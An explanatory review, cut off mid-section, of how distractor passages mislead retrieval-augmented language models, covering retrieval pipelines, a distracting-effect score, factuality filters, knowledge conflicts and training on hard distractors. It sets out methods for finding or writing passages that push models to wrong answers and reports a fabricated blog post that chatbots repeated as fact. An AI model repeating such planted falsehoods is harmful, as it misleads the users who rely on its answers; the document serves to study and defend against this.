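# Distractor passages, hallucination and the reliability of factuality filters in retrieval-augmented language models

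## Retrieval, distractors and factuality filters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software fetches relevant passages of text and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model alone relies on what it learned in training, which stops at a certain date and excludes private documents. Retrieval lets the model work from a company's files or yesterday's news without further training. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that isn't in its parameters.

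Retrieval augmentation depends on the quality of the retrieved passages. Some passages look relevant but do not support the correct answer, and some are false. Such passages are called distractors, and they may cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. One response is to let the model write its answer and then have a second program, called a factuality filter, delete the doubtful statements. Some filters come with a statistical guarantee, but plausible false statements can violate the assumptions behind it.

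### From question to answer

Before a system can take questions, its builders cut a collection of documents, such as all of Wikipedia, into passages of a workable size. The simplest method is to cut after a fixed number of words, with some overlap between passages. This is fast but sometimes splits a thought in two. The builders then index the passages.

When a question arrives, a retriever searches the index. Tang and colleagues describe two main families of retrievers. Sparse retrievers, for which BM25 is the standard, match exact words, so they handle names and identifiers well but paraphrase badly. Dense retrievers convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This lets them match a passage that makes the same point in other words. Many systems run both and merge their rankings.

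This first search is designed to miss nothing useful, so it also returns a fair number of irrelevant passages. A reranker, often a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then reorders the results by relevance. The system adds the top few passages to the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but it still answers from text that a retriever chose.

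Nothing in this basic chain checks whether a passage is true. Retrievers and rerankers score how well a passage matches a question, so a passage about the right song but the wrong film can score well. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a fairly ordinary pipeline, which searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a dense retriever and reordered the top 20 passages with a reranker. Among the passages that lacked the answer, those ranked near the top were the most likely to mislead a model, and adding the reranker made those in the top positions more misleading. The researchers' explanation is that a useless passage that gets through two rounds of matching must closely resemble a useful one, so the answering model is liable to make the same mistake as the search.

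### One song, two films

Amiraz and colleagues asked Falcon-3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The prompt contained a supporting passage about Willie Nelson's song, which explained that the film's executive producer had approached Nelson about writing something for the soundtrack. According to the next passage, titled "Classic Songs in Films", the belief that the song first appeared in the 1980 film *Smokey and the Bandit II* is "just a popular misconception". The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

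A careful reader would have used that passage to rule the film out. When the researchers replaced it with a passage about other Willie Nelson songs in other films, the same model gave the right answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the misleading passage, following instructions for passages that offer a wrong answer together with a disclaimer. Such text may be rare in practice, but Amiraz and colleagues also give examples from Wikipedia, which are, if anything, more worrying because they are so ordinary. Asked when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), Llama-3.2-3B had the right passage in its prompt but answered September 29, 2007, the date a later dubbed version began on the same channel. That date came from another passage of the same encyclopedia article. Asked when the first airbag went into a car (the 1970s), Qwen-2.5-7B answered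 1987, from a passage about the Porsche 944 Turbo, the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment. The researchers used the standard retriever and reranker for *One Piece*, but for the airbag question they had adjusted the retriever to steer away from the correct answer.

Neither passage need contain a single false statement. Each gives a correct answer to a slightly different question.

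### Four kinds of passage

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, sort retrieved passages into four kinds by what they contain. The table applies their scheme to the song question. The counterfactual page in the table is imaginary.

| Kind | What it contains | Example for the song question |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Support for the correct answer | The passage about the producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* |
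| Counterfactual | Support for a wrong answer | A page stating that Nelson wrote the song for *Smokey and the Bandit II* |
| Related but insufficient | The right topic, but not enough to answer from | The passage about Nelson's other songs in films |
| Irrelevant | Nothing to do with the question | A history of the airbag |

A distractor passage is one that seems relevant but does not support the correct answer, so the term covers both counterfactual passages and related but insufficient ones. Usage varies. Amiraz and colleagues call every passage without the answer "irrelevant", including ones that Liu and colleagues would call counterfactual.

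The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage is hard to classify under this scheme. It mentions a wrong answer only to reject it, so its content is related but insufficient, yet it affected Falcon-3-3B as a counterfactual passage would. The harm a passage does depends on the model as well as the text. A hard distractor is therefore defined relative to a given model, as a distractor passage that the model is very likely to answer from when it should decline. Amiraz and colleagues estimate this likelihood by giving the model only that passage, telling it to decline if the answer is missing, and computing the probability that it answers anyway.

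For the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, that probability was about 0.97 or higher in all three of the 3-billion-parameter models tested, between 0.31 and 0.44 in the three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and 0.04 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Falcon-3-3B's score is less informative because that model often fails to follow the instruction to decline, whatever the passage contains. The *One Piece* passage scored 1.0 on all seven models, so larger size does not protect a model from every distractor.

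### Unfaithful and untrue

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists them as faithfulness hallucination, in which an answer departs from the text that the system supplied, and factuality hallucination, in which an answer is wrong about the world.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. It treats truth as a separate problem, because checking truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which authority to use. Under this definition, a hallucination can be true. In the paper's example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is correct but unfaithful to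 the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998.

A false passage can produce the opposite result. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes a blog post in which a journalist made up a story about their own skill at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the story to users as fact, in less than 24 hours according to Futurism. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, also repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some of the chatbots' answers noted that the post might be a joke, so the journalist added a line saying it was not satire, which seems to have worked.

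If an answer simply repeats a post that contains an error, it is faithful to its source, so comparing the two will not reveal the error.

In the song example, Falcon-3-3B's answer was untrue and also unfaithful to both passages, since one supports a different film and the other denies the link. If the second passage had instead stated that Nelson wrote the song for *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the same answer would have been faithful to one passage and unfaithful to the other. It is not obvious what "faithful to the supplied text" means when the passages contradict each other.

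An audit of a RAG system has to check both the sources and how the answers use them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's summaries, treats source quality and the fidelity of claims as separate research questions.

### How a factuality filter works

A factuality filter operates on the finished answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a four-step design. First, a language model splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. A scorer then rates how likely each claim is to be true, and the filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. Its designers compute this threshold from labelled examples so that a promised share of filtered answers will contain no false claim. Finally, a language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

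In one example, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist. The original gave his date and place of birth and credited him with three nominations for a Governor General's Award. The filter removed these claims but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books on Canadian politics and history, and his teaching. Other answers lost more. One listed four people called John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist.

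A filter can only remove claims. If it deletes the claim that "On the Road Again" is in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, it does not supply the correct film, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the user gets nothing because the answer contained no other claim.

Much depends on the information available to the scorer. Mohri and Hashimoto's practical scorers used no retrieved text. One had GPT-4 rate its confidence in each claim. Another had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how often the claim reappeared. In a RAG system, the scorer can also check each claim against a reference text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, give a reference to the answering model and, in most of their tests, to the scorer. For a biography, the reference is the person's Wikipedia page. They assume an "oracle retriever", which always finds material that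 contains the correct answer or allows a reader to deduce it. This is a sensible way to study the filter separately from the search, but real retrievers don't always find such material.

Without the assumption, retrieval errors can cause filtering errors. A competent scorer should rate the *Smokey and the Bandit II* claim low when checking it against the gold passage, but high when checking it against a counterfactual page. In the second case the scorer would still be working correctly, because the page does support the claim.

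### A false passage and a false claim

The word "distractor" is used for both inputs to the model and parts of its output. A distractor passage is text that the retriever fetched and the model reads before answering. A distractor claim is a plausible false statement in the answer, whether the model produced it or an experimenter put it there.

Amiraz and colleagues put bad passages into the prompt and graded the answers without filtering them. Chen and colleagues did not alter the passages. They took finished answers and had gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, turn a share of the true claims into false ones that a model might plausibly invent. They then asked the model whether it might have produced each false claim itself, and generated a new one whenever it answered no. Their experiment therefore tests whether a scorer can recognise a convincing falsehood when given a sound reference. It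 does not directly test what happens when the retriever returns false information.

Chen and colleagues cite distraction by irrelevant input as one reason why false claims appear in answers, and the song example shows how that can happen. But a model can also generate a false claim when the retrieved passages are good, and a distractor passage may not affect the answer.

The claims a model copies from a false passage also differ from those Chen and colleagues inserted, because the retrieved text supports the copied claims. A filter that checks claims against the same text probably has a harder task than the one in their tests.

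## 2017 to 2025: how distraction was noticed and then measured

Before the term "retrieval-augmented generation" existed, researchers knew that extra text could mislead a question-answering system. In the early experiments, they wrote the misleading text themselves. Later they used passages that a retriever had returned, and by 2025 they had a way to score how distracting a single passage is.

### Sentences added to a test

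In 2017 the usual test of machine reading was SQuAD, a set of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer to each question is a series of consecutive words in its paragraph. The standard score, F1, measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, which made machine reading look nearly solved.

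Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that the systems were mostly matching keywords. They tested this by adding one sentence, built from the question, to the end of each paragraph and leaving the question unchanged. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", then added a stock false answer, Central Park, to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar of such sentences and discarded any that contradicted the correct answer. The added sentence in this example concerns a different network and a different market, so the paragraph still supports only one answer.

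Adding a distractor sentence lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. This was a worst case, because the procedure tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the most damaging one. With a single sentence picked at random, the systems averaged about 47, while human readers dropped 3.4 points to 89.2. In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined most closely, 96.6% of wrong answers came from the added sentence. These systems did better on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves little for a keyword matcher to match.

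Jia and Liang also trained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different stock answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the training. It seems to have learned to skip the last sentence and reject a few familiar false answers.

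These systems only extracted answers from paragraphs. Six years later, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found a similar weakness in general-purpose language models. They took 100 school arithmetic problems, each of which at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and made thousands of variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence said that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Under one prompting method, the model then answered that Maria buys soap every ten months and spends $960.

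The main model tested was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which a worked example leads the model to reason in steps, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the variants. It solved every tested variant for only 6% of the problems, and the best of the basic prompting methods reached 18%. Distracting sentences on the problem's own topic lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones did (63.1% against 80.7%).

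Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. Even with voting and the best prompting method, the model got at least one variant wrong for more than half of the problems.

The models in that study are long obsolete, but newer models have the same weakness. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on synthetic arithmetic problems with exactly controlled distractors. Irrelevant text affected both the steps the models chose and their arithmetic. Training on strong distractors improved results even on problems unlike the training ones, which is more encouraging than what Jia and Liang had found.

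### From inserted sentences to retrieved passages

Testing a model with an artificial sentence can reveal a weakness but doesn't measure how much ordinary retrieval triggers it. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on five sets of questions. The model answered with no retrieved text, with the top result from Google Search, or with a passage retrieved for a different question.

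Adding Google's top result to the prompt improved accuracy on three of the five question sets but lowered it on the other two, which require several steps of common-sense reasoning (one question is whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros). Adding passages retrieved for other questions lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average.

The researchers then read 240 cases in which the model had been right without retrieval and wrong with a low-ranked or random passage. They judged that the passage had caused the error in 73% of these cases. For Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries that most of the later studies also use, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was low-ranked and 37% of the time when it was random. So a model often copies a wrong answer from a passage on the right topic, but an unrelated passage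 can also lead it to a wrong answer that the passage doesn't contain.

Yoran and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a small model judged whether the passage supported the answer. If the passage didn't, the system used Llama's answer without retrieval. This prevented most of the harm but also discarded many useful passages. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a mixture of top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. For Natural Questions, they needed only 1,000 training examples. Given Google's top result, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7 on that set, while Llama-2-70B, which is five times its size but was not fine-tuned this way, scored 42.4 at best.

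They credit the mixture for the trained model's robustness, but their evidence for this is fairly narrow. Compared with training on top-ranked passages alone, the mixture added an average of 3.2 points when the test passages were random but only 0.4 when they were low-ranked search results. The mixture therefore helped mainly with unrelated passages, which are presumably the easiest to ignore.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) focused on the contrast between related and random passages. For 10,000 queries from Natural Questions, they gave several small models the gold passage along with either related passages, which ranked high in the search but lacked the answer, or random passages from Wikipedia.

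With the gold passage alone, Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. In the most favourable arrangement, with the gold passage right before the question, adding one related passage cut this to 42.8%, and adding 18 cut it to 37.8%. One random passage in the same arrangement lowered accuracy by about 8 points, but with 18 it was 55.9%, and with 14 it was slightly higher than with none. When the gold passage was farthest from the question, 18 random passages lowered accuracy to 34.7% and 18 related ones lowered it to 23.5%.

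The paper became known for the stranger finding that filling up the prompt with random passages improved accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. This was in a more realistic set-up, where the model received whatever the retriever had found. The result seemed to suggest that builders of RAG systems should add noise on purpose.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the benefit of adding random passages, but traced most of it to the answer format. The original setup asked for an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), told the model to write "NO-RES" if the answer was missing, and cut off the output after fifteen tokens. Models often ran out of space, or declined to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. Some of these failures were more common when the prompt held only the gold passage, so adding random text appeared to help.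 Llama-3-8B's score rose from 14.6% with the gold passage alone to 68.7% with twelve random passages added, but only because it had been writing placeholder text instead of answers.

When the researchers rewrote the prompt and allowed 100 tokens, the benefit disappeared. Fourteen random passages lowered the scores of the five models they tested by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The finding that random passages help has therefore not held up, though they still do little harm, at least when the gold passage is next to the question.

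Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the harm from related passages on Llama 2, but only with the original prompt. The 14-point loss from a single related passage may therefore be partly due to that prompt's awkward instructions. Later measurements with a simpler prompt showed smaller losses.

### Better search, worse mistakes

If related passages are the harmful ones, improving the retriever might have a downside. Cuconasu and colleagues had already seen a hint of this. They tried a second retriever trained with an emphasis on hard cases, expecting it might separate useful passages from near misses more cleanly, but its near misses were slightly more harmful than those of their standard retriever.

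Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, compared BM25, the standard keyword method, with a dense retriever called e5. On Natural Questions, e5 was clearly the better search tool, with recall of 0.90 within the top 40 passages against 0.73 for BM25. But as the researchers passed more of e5's results to a model, accuracy rose at first and then fell or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped only a little.

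Adding passages raises the chance of including the answer but also adds distractors, so this comparison mixes two effects. In a second experiment, the researchers kept one gold passage in the prompt and varied only the source of the wrong ones. Wrong passages from e5 hurt performance more than those from BM25 or those chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, performed well with random wrong passages but not with retrieved ones.

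The second experiment guarantees a gold passage, and finding one is the main thing a good retriever does, so these results are not a reason to prefer a poor retriever. They are a better argument against "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to find one fact in a long text that is otherwise usually unrelated to the question. Jin and colleagues point out that a model can do well on such a test and still struggle with real search results.

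The researchers also tried putting the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the prompt, because models tend to make less use of the middle of a long one. This helped when there were many passages but made almost no difference when there were few. Fine-tuning on retrieved passages, including wrong ones, helped more, and accuracy then fell less steeply as passages were added. Training on BM25's passages gave better results with one unfamiliar retriever and training on e5's gave better results with another, but a mixture worked best overall. As in 2017, some of what a model learned was specific to the distractors it had trained on.

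All this work used short passages of text. *MUDDLE* (2026) extends the comparison of topical and random distractors to whole documents with both text and images.

### A score for each passage

Up to this point, researchers had identified distractors by where they came from. If a passage ranked high and lacked the answer, it counted, whether or not it misled anyone. Amiraz and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no label with a number, the probability that a model, given only that passage, answers when it should decline. They call this the distracting effect (DE) of the passage:

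**DE = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)**

A score near 0 means the model almost certainly declines, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. A program runs the prompt through the model once and reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", the phrase the model is told to write if the passage lacks the answer.

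The researchers first had to remove useful passages, which were those that contained the correct answer verbatim or that a separate model classified as implying it. Most of the remaining scores were close to one extreme or the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, 72% were below 0.2 or above 0.8. The researchers called passages scoring above 0.8 "hard" and those scoring below 0.2 "weak".

The main weakness of the measure is that a model may answer from memory. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the passage describes a Danish castle. If the model ignores its instructions and answers "Shakespeare", the passage gets a high score even though it did not mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to compare passages for the same question, and that memory would raise all of those scores by a similar amount. This is a reasonable defence of the rankings, but it works less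 well for the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, which they apply across different questions. A harmless passage could end up in the hard group because the model already knows the answer.

The score also has smaller problems. It depends on one exact phrase, so a model that declines to answer using different wording would appear distracted. It also doesn't measure whether the answer is wrong. It therefore needed checking against actual errors, which the researchers did.

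### Finding and writing hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues studied hard distractors for about 4,700 questions from four public question sets. To find them, they started with ordinary retrieval, using e5 with and without a reranker, and took the highest-ranked passage that lacked the answer.

Their second method searched for passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. The researchers subtracted the embedding of the correct answer from that of the question and searched with the result:

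**search vector = E(question) − λ · E(answer)**

Here E is the retriever's embedding, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. With λ at 0.5, the search returned almost the same passages as before. At 2, it returned off-topic passages, and the average distracting effect dropped to 0.08. The researchers chose a value of 1.

Some questions have no good distractors in the collection, for instance when only one document covers the subject. For these cases the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passage. The table shows the sample passages from Claude's instructions for the question "In which city would you find the Petronas twin towers?", whose answer is Kuala Lumpur.

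| Type | What the passage does | Sample passage, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Gives true information that doesn't answer the question | How to buy tickets for the towers, and a travel agency with its main offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | Describes an imagined or past situation with a different answer | Planners considered building the towers in Petaling Jaya |
| Negation | Offers a wrong answer and rejects it | Petaling Jaya has many attractions, although the towers aren't there |
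| Modal statement | Offers a wrong answer as a guess | Selena Gomez isn't sure, but thinks the towers are in Petaling Jaya |

The types overlap in practice. The passage about Willie Nelson's song came from the modal instructions, but it reads more like a negation.

On average, modal statements were the most distracting of the generated types, and related-topic passages were the least. A wrong answer can evidently mislead a model even when the passage presents it as a guess. Passages found by ordinary retrieval with a reranker were more distracting than any of the generated types, so a normal search pipeline is already good at finding distractors. But for about 48% of the questions, one of the other methods produced a more distracting passage. A test that uses only retrieved passages will therefore underestimate how badly a model can go wrong.

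Wrong passages that remain after reranking are more distracting on average, because they have passed a second test of apparent relevance. This doesn't show that rerankers make answers less accurate overall. The average leaves out a reranker's main benefit, which is to move gold passages up and push wrong ones out, so a system with a reranker may well pass fewer distractors to the model.

### What a hard distractor costs

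The formula scores a passage on its own, but in a working system the prompt often contains the gold passage too. So Amiraz and colleagues asked seven models questions from Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, and then with one weak or one hard distractor added. They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model, smallest first | Gold passage alone | With a hard distractor | With a weak distractor |
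|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 67.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 75.2 | 80.1 |

A hard distractor lowered every model's accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, although the correct answer was in the prompt each time. A weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. This is the best evidence that the score measures something real, because the researchers obtained it without a gold passage in the prompt and it still predicted which passages would lower accuracy when one was there.

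Larger models were somewhat less affected by hard distractors. The three smallest models lost about 11 points each, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.9. The larger model's true advantage is probably greater, because a passage counts as hard only relative to a particular model, and fewer passages are generally hard for larger models. The table shows the loss when a hard distractor is present but does not measure how often each model would encounter one in use.

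Largely the same passages distracted all seven models. Amiraz and colleagues compared the models' rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and found very high correlations. They conclude that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. If so, a builder could use a small, cheap model to find passages likely to distract a large one.

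Even with a high correlation over thousands of passages, models can disagree widely about a single one. One of the paper's examples asks who started the rhyme "Roses are red, violets are blue", which goes back to Edmund Spenser. A distractor Claude wrote about medieval French poetry scored 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.09 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the agreement between models may also come from the questions. If all the models have memorized an answer, they may all give it despite the instruction to decline, which would raise the scores of every passage for that question across all the models.

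### Training on hard distractors

Finally, Amiraz and colleagues used their distractors for training. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each paired with five passages and the correct answer. One training set used the top five retrieved passages, and another used the top five after reranking. In the "hard" set, half of the questions had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one.

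They then tested the models on other questions, using equal shares of passages from the three methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

| Training passages | No relevant passage in the prompt | Relevant passage in the prompt | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrieved | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Reranked | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
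| Hard | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Without a relevant passage, training on hard distractors raised accuracy from 12.8% to 32.0%, well above the other two methods. With a relevant passage, the model trained on hard distractors scored 59.8%, which was better than the untrained model but below the 63.2% it reached after training on ordinary reranked passages. Training on hard distractors may have made the model slightly too likely to disregard the passages it is given.

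The hard-trained model's overall lead of 2.4 points depends on the mix of test questions. On the third of the test with hard distractors, it scored 47.6% and the other two trained models scored 39.1%. On ordinary retrieved passages it came last of the three, with 51.8% against 54.9% for the model trained on such passages. On reranked passages it scored 50.8%, about the same as with no fine-tuning, while the model trained on reranked passages scored 55.9%. For this model and this kind of question, training on hard distractors raises the overall score only if hard distractors are common.

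The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained more. On two other sets, TriviaQA and WebQA, its overall accuracy was about 7 points or more above that of the untrained model and the models trained on ordinary passages. It also improved somewhat on ordinary retrieved passages from those sets, even though none of its training questions came from either set.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the difficulty of the passages. Half of the hard training examples had no relevant passage, while the share in the ordinary training sets was probably closer to a fifth, judging by scores on test questions built the same way. A model that sees more questions without useful passages gets more practice at answering them, whether or not the distractors are hard. A fairer comparison would keep the share of such questions the same across training sets.

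In training, the target was always the correct answer, even when none of the five passages contained it, so the model could produce it only by disregarding the passages and relying on memory. That works for questions about famous songs and old television series, which may have appeared in the model's original training data. It won't work for questions about a company's private files or yesterday's news, where the model has no memory to draw on and should decline to answer. Yoran and colleagues had worried about a related danger, that training on questions a model can't answer would teach it to make things up, and they left out single-step questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The hard-trained Llama-3.1-8B still failed to give the correct answer to 68% of the questions without a relevant passage, and the accuracy figures don't separate refusals from false answers.

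## Why a model follows a false passage

Fine-tuning on hard distractors seems to work largely by making a model rely more on its memory. Yet models often give a passage's wrong answer even when they already have the right one in memory. To explain this, researchers have studied how models weigh memory against the prompt, the internal parts that copy text, what training rewards, and a possible bias towards machine-written text. More than one of these may contribute to the same error.

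### When memory and passage disagree

A knowledge conflict arises when text in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that early experiments gave nearly opposite results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with another, and models kept their memorized answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models followed them 96% of the time. The results probably differ because swapping one name can leave the rest of a passage inconsistent with the change, while a freshly written passage is coherent throughout.

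*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, and altered the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts. When a model's memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model's memory wrong, both models followed the document about 90% of the time, so Opus wasn't just ignoring documents.

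Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation (the reference answer is 30 mg). It answered 45 mg when the document listed that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg.

The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This is a correlation, and the questions a model answers confidently may differ from the rest in other ways. Wu and colleagues then compared the model's confidence with and without the document, on a percentile scale,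 and kept the more confident answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model also kept more of its wrong answers from memory.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured the strength of a memory by its consistency. They asked each question in seven wordings, grouped the matching answers and computed:

**S = Σ (Nᵢ / n) · log(Nᵢ / n)**

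Here n is the number of wordings and Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. Seven matching answers score 0, six matching answers and one different one score about −0.4, and seven different answers score about −1.9. A model kept its own answer against a contradicting passage more often when its memory of that answer was stronger. GPT-4 kept its own answer on almost half of the Natural Questions items. Models were also more likely to accept evidence when it appeared in several paraphrases than when one statement was repeated word for word. This is a concern for web search, where many pages restate one another.

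These models are now old. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using questions about news events. They first asked each model each question without a passage to see whether it knew the answer, then supplied a passage supporting a planted false answer. Their baseline prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. A second prompt, "Verify", told the model to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to use it as the primary basis for its decision. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the planted answer, for events before its training cutoff.

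| Model | Baseline, answer known | Baseline, answer unknown | Verify, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 94.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 91.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 53.8 | 82.3 |

Every model resisted false passages better when it had the answer in memory. The errors in the "known" columns are more serious than those in the "unknown" column, because retrieval is meant to supply facts that a model lacks, and a model without the answer in memory has little basis for rejecting a coherent passage.

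The Verify results are the strongest causal evidence here because only the instructions changed, not the questions or passages. One question asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and a passage falsely named Julián Castro. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra, but with the Verify prompt it answered Castro. A well-written false passage is relevant and internally consistent, so it passes most of the checks that the Verify prompt asks for.

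The models could still produce the right answers. GPT-5.1 switched from a correct answer to the planted one on 552 questions under Verify, but it gave the correct answer again on 546 of them when a prompt gave priority to its own knowledge. The prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show which words mattered. It also counts an answer as known based on a single reply. Language models wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no human checked the grades.

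Telling a model to ignore the passage doesn't reliably work either. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory alone. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it with an implausible claim, and 33.7% when the contradicting claim was plausible. For example, if a model believes that boulders thrown out by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. The plausible claims came from real sources that disagree, so some may have been true. The scores therefore measure how often the model followed the instruction, which is not always how often it was right.

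However, models showed no strong preference for the more plausible text when the researchers told them to use only the passage or gave them two conflicting passages.

Small changes in wording can determine whether a model answers from memory or follows a false passage. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Changing only the form of the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", shifted the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. A single figure for how often a model follows its context is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

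Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models may get known facts wrong because a strong association can outweigh a condition stated in the prompt. In their example, a model asked whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi did *not* formulate special relativity picks Einstein. This resembles the passage that named *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to reject it. But their experiments used no retrieved passages, and the association came from training, so the parallel is only suggestive.

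### Copying heads and robustness neurons

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is writing, and some, called copying heads, pass it on largely unchanged. Feed-forward networks store much of what the model learned in training. A natural hypothesis is that copying heads make the model more likely to answer from the passage, and feed-forward networks make it more likely to answer from memory.

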